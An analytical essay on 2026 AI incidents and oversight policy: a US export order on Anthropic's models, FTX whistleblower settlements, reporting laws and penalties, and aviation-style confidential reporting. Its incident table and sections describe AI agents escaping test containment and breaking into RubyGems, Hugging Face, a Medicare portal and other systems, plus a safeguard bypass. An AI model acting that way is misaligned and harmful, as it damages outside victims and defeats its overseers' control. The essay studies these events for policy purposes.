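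The two sides disagree about what caused the order. Anthropic, which had a product to defend, said it understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had seen this method find only a few minor, known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. A senior official, speaking anonymously, told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the model had led to the controls and that the government had lost trust in Anthropic (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter.

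The legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. The department had used its power to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review explains two problems. First, the department cited a regulation about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. Second, the rules count showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the company releases the technology itself, and Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights or code. The department could reply that competitors can extract some of the technology by training their own models on large numbers of those answers. A company challenged the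 order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's June order on early access. Early access looks less voluntary if a company that declines can expect a similar letter.

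The episode is strong evidence that a frontier developer cannot easily escape its home government's authority. Anthropic had strong reasons to resist and disagreed publicly, but it obeyed within hours. The Bahamian regulator also moved quickly once it decided to act, suspending FTX's licence in a day, but the customers' money was already gone. The American government acted before the two models had caused any known harm, though it is not clear that it had understood the danger correctly.

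A power like this is hard to rely on because nobody wrote down when the government would use it. A developer that wants to comply does not know which flaw would lead to a shutdown, and officials can treat a company they dislike more harshly than one they favour. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* suggested a vendetta, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contracts. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but the government could more easily refute the accusation if it had published a standard and applied it to every developer. The negotiations were private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious problem or the government dropped a weak case.

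In its statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Such a law would need to cover internal deployment, which the June order barely restricted. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its American employees could keep using both, including to help build the next model.

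## What makes a company report bad news to its overseer?

No overseer can inspect every unreleased model, so she will often learn of a problem only if someone inside the company tells her. Several people who worked for FTX complained about how it ran its business, and FTX paid them without investigating their complaints.

### What FTX did with complaints

The Delaware bankruptcy court appointed Robert Cleary, a former prosecutor, to examine the investigations into FTX. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) describes settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. Cleary relied largely on Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for the bankrupt company. FTX had kept no record of complaints, so the firm's lawyers had to read every severance agreement to find them.

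An attorney at Alameda raised concerns about its governance and said it was handling customers' funds without the required licence. Daniel Friedberg, Alameda's general counsel, fired the attorney, who received $2 million after less than three months in the job. An employee of FTX US who alleged insider trading got $1.8 million after less than two months on a salary of $200,000 a year. FTX then hired that employee's law firm for five years at more than $200,000 a month. By the time of the bankruptcy, the law firm had produced one three-page memorandum, written by someone who was not a lawyer.

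An executive at FTX US wrote to Bankman-Fried and two others that the group had misled regulators and investors. Friedberg told the executive he should not have written the letter and suggested he apologise. The executive resigned in September 2022 with a settlement that Cleary put at more than $16 million. Cleary did not name the executive. Brett Harrison, who ran FTX US and resigned that month, said he was not paid $16 million and had signed only an exit agreement, according to DL News.

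Most of the complaints concerned market manipulation, weak controls or missing licences, but one whistleblower alleged commingling. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later concluded that FTX had dismissed this person for inappropriate conduct. That may be true, and companies often settle weak claims to avoid a lawsuit. But customers' money was missing, and Quinn Emanuel found no sign that FTX's lawyers did anything about the complaint except try to settle it.

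Two of FTX's own lawyers also knew that the exchange's software could not liquidate Alameda. Ryne Miller, the general counsel of FTX US, learned of this exemption in the summer of 2022, and Can Sun, the general counsel of the main exchange, learned of it in August or September. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Miller knew Alameda was spending customers' money, and Sun testified that he learned of the spending on 7 November, four days before the bankruptcy. An official who had heard about the exemption that summer could have asked how far below zero Alameda's balance had gone.

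The $25 million that bought silence was about 0.3 percent of the money missing from the exchange. Lying cost even less at the time. When the FDIC objected to Harrison's tweet about insured deposits, it demanded a correction but did not fine anyone. Bankman-Fried had promoted FTX as a safe place to trade, and a jury did not convict him until a year after the collapse, as the ABA Journal noted.

### Five incidents from 2026

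AI developers had plenty of bad news to report in 2026, when their agents repeatedly got into other people's systems during training or testing.

| Whose systems | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim and the government heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | Anthropic, on 30 July |
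| RubyGems, a software library (OpenAI's agents) | From 11 May | Unclear | RubyGems noticed at once, but apparently OpenAI did not tell it who was responsible | RubyGems, on 12 May; outside researchers named OpenAI on 11 September |
| A German-language wiki (OpenAI's agents) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers and Reuters, on 4 September |
| An Australian Medicare portal (an OpenAI agent) | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | Unclear; California's November complaint covers access to Australian government sites |
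| Hugging Face, a host for AI models (OpenAI's agents) | 11 to 13 July | Warning signs from late May; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face noticed by itself and went to the police; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI, on 21 July |

OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems with malicious software packages, and the site had to stop registering new users for several days. Its security staff announced the attack but did not know who was behind it. Four months later, three researchers traced it to OpenAI, which confirmed the incident and said its agents had been carrying out benign tasks. RubyGems found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in stealing users' credentials (The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*).

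According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, researchers understood from people close to RubyGems that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations: OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it had found the attack and said nothing. A duty to report would have helped only in the second case, because OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not found.

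The researchers were also lucky that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed author. Another developer's agents might leave no such clue. RubyGems knew someone was attacking it, but only OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker.

### What OpenAI knew before Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face has the most detailed timeline, and most of it comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it was supposed to do neither. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI closed some of the gaps and restarted its tests on 7 July, and the break-in began four days later.

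According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios said more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

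Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, as KQED reported. It published a notice on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing whose agents had attacked it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

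That is fast, and nothing in the timeline resembles Bankman-Fried's concealment. On OpenAI's account, the bad news got stuck between a research team and the people responsible for security. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, could not test this account. It covered 18 days starting on 26 June, according to Mission Local, and the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed its security failures. An overseer therefore still has only OpenAI's word for what happened to the May warning.

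In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three outside organisations (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) during misconfigured tests, some of which Irregular ran. It disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April, about three months before the public heard of it.

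There may be many more cases. California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of them all (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks.

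### Which incidents must a developer report?

California's SB 53 already required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. None of the summer's incidents triggered this requirement (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Mission Local reported that an official from the office told legislators the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold".

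The threshold is high because the law defines such an incident in four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights or takes them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff described this as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
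- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last definition could have applied. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but its agents were supposed to stay inside it, so the exception for tests fits poorly. The state could still say that the agents had not shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers' summaries of internal risk may not alert the state quickly either, since they are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developers choose (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

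OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law it lobbied against. It has proposed that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. The passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting. If the amendment covered only monitoring, a developer could learn of an attack, but the amendment would not require it to tell the victim.

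New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If that rule had applied to the Medicare portal incident, OpenAI's report on 10 September would have been at least a week late, because OpenAI learned of the access in August. Under a 15-day rule, the report would have been on time if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the weeks between 18 June and the discovery, because both start only when the company learns of the incident.

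Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". What this covers is disputed. The Act's definition lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It does not mention cyberattacks. The break-in at Hugging Face would not count on a narrow reading, but it might on a broader one if the private data the agents obtained included personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right.

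OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But an internal research model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that its developer never puts on the market.

### What the penalties amount to

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty |
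|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm O'Melveny notes that only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, at which the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The Business Times put OpenAI's rate at more than $40 billion the same month, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. New York's higher penalty of $3 million is less than an hour's revenue for either company.

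For companies as large as these two, the maximum European fine is about 11 days' revenue, or roughly $2 billion for Anthropic. A fine that large would matter to any board, but the Commission would first have to decide what counts as a serious incident.

### Employees who go outside the company

FTX's whistleblowers took their complaints to the people they were complaining about. Friedberg, one of FTX's lawyers, handled most of the settlements with them. The bankrupt company has since sued him, alleging among other things that he helped set up a bank account used to divert funds. An employee who knew this would have had little reason to trust the company's lawyers with a complaint.

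SB 53 gives some employees of AI developers another way to report bad news. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or sign a contract that stops them from doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update each whistleblower monthly on what they are doing about the complaint. They must brief their directors on complaints every quarter, but may not brief a director on a complaint that accuses that director.

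These rules protect only "certain employees", as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* notes, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while working on something else might not qualify. She would also have to decide whether the danger was catastrophic, and a break-in at one company might not be. California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reports that a law was broken, but she may not know whether one was.

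OpenAI's exit agreements show why the ban on contracts matters. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI dropped it. For some employees, the shares were worth far more than the settlements FTX paid to most of its whistleblowers.

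The SEC pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Someone whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money. The CFTC has a similar programme. Both programmes existed while FTX was paying its critics, so rewards alone do not guarantee that a warning reaches an official in time. SB 53 offers no reward, and a share of a $1 million penalty would not compensate many engineers for losing their careers.

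### Liability for what a company tells the public

A company can also break the law by making a false statement, even if it had no duty to report anything. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. An executive who never heard about a warning can more easily claim good faith than one who read it, so the rule gives careless companies some protection.

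When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older and broader laws, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. His office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state claims that OpenAI had promised strict controls and constant oversight, while its staff ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

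OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. Other overseers may learn the most from the dispute over the state's investigation, in which Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public blog posts and heavily edited documents. If a court agrees, it will have found that a company can publish long reports about an incident and still withhold what an investigator asks for.

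California wants $2,500 for each violation. Eighty violations would come to $200,000, though courts sometimes count one violation for every person misled, which could make the total far larger. The state is also asking the judge to change how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged practices (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Either order would cost the company much more than $200,000.

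Anthropic has faced another kind of liability since it listed its shares in November. Investors who bought the shares can sue over a materially false statement in the listing documents without proving that anyone meant to lie. Later statements to investors can lead to SEC penalties if they are deliberately or recklessly false, and an executive who lies wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. These consequences are a stronger reason to be accurate than the loss of eight minutes' revenue.

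But securities law protects shareholders. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule against a company that stays silent, unless the silence makes something else it said misleading. Listed companies must announce a cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule probably does not apply when a company's agents attack someone else. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", so a lawyer may advise the company to publish fewer exact claims, which are the ones an overseer can check.

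The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, one of its officials confirmed in September (Reuters, 2026, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. It can also demand documents from every company at once, which would partly answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

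### When does silence pay?

Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it would cost *R* in repairs, lawsuits and lost sales. If the company hides it, there is a chance *q* that someone else will expose it, and then it will pay *R* anyway plus a penalty *F* for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper when

*R* < *q*(*R* + *F*)

which is the same as *F* > *R*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

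In a hypothetical case, reporting bad news would cost a company $100 million, and being caught hiding it would cost the same amount plus a penalty. If the chance of exposure is 25 percent, the penalty has to be above $300 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding. If the chance is 90 percent, a penalty of about $11 million is enough. With a penalty of $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, a company that cared only about money would report only if the chance of exposure was about 99 percent or higher.

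OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents that no law required them to report, so they evidently consider more than fines. A company caught hiding something may lose its customers' trust, which is part of *F*, and many of its staff care about safety for its own sake. An overseer can still use the formula to decide where to put her effort. Whistleblowers, victims who know whom to contact, and researchers who can trace an attack all raise *q*, which makes every penalty more effective.

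Heavy penalties can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Suppose the law imposes a $200 million fine for any break-in by a company's agents, whoever reports it, and a break-in has a 25 percent chance of being exposed if the company never looks. A developer that searches its logs, finds a break-in and reports it would pay $200 million, but its expected fine would be $50 million if it never looked. Doubling the fine would double this $150 million difference.

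This is a good objection to large fines for incidents, but a weaker one to large fines for hiding them. If the law cut the fine to $40 million for a company that reported promptly, looking for incidents and reporting them would again cost less than not looking. A legislature could also remove any gain from knowing less by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs, with a separate penalty for failing to do so. An inspector could check for compliance before anything went wrong.

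### What pilots get for reporting a mistake

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to other airlines.

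The Federal Aviation Administration created a confidential system for reporting mistakes. Pilots distrusted the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Similarly, the FAA generally does not fine an airline for an inadvertent violation if the airline reports it before the agency finds out and then fixes the cause.

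These programmes have limits. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had misled the FAA about 737 MAX software that played a part in two crashes, which killed 346 people. Pilots can report what they see in the cockpit, but they could not have reported what Boeing's staff had kept from them. Confidential reporting would not have exposed FTX either, because Bankman-Fried was hiding deliberate theft, which no sensible immunity would have covered.

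The 2026 incidents look more like the mistakes that aviation's reporting system was designed to handle. A developer could report an agent's escape to a state or federal office within days, and the office could warn other developers about the weakness while the company fixed it. Removing the developer's name from the report would do little to hide its identity, since so few companies train frontier models. The law would instead have to protect the company by limiting the penalty when it reports promptly. California already exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the Legislature's summary of SB 53, so a developer can report to the state without also informing its competitors.

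A company that reports an incident confidentially should still tell the victim. A pilot who reports a near miss has usually harmed nobody, but RubyGems spent days cleaning up after an attack and went four months without knowing who had caused it. It needed to know which of its systems the agents had entered and what they had taken, and OpenAI could have told it privately.
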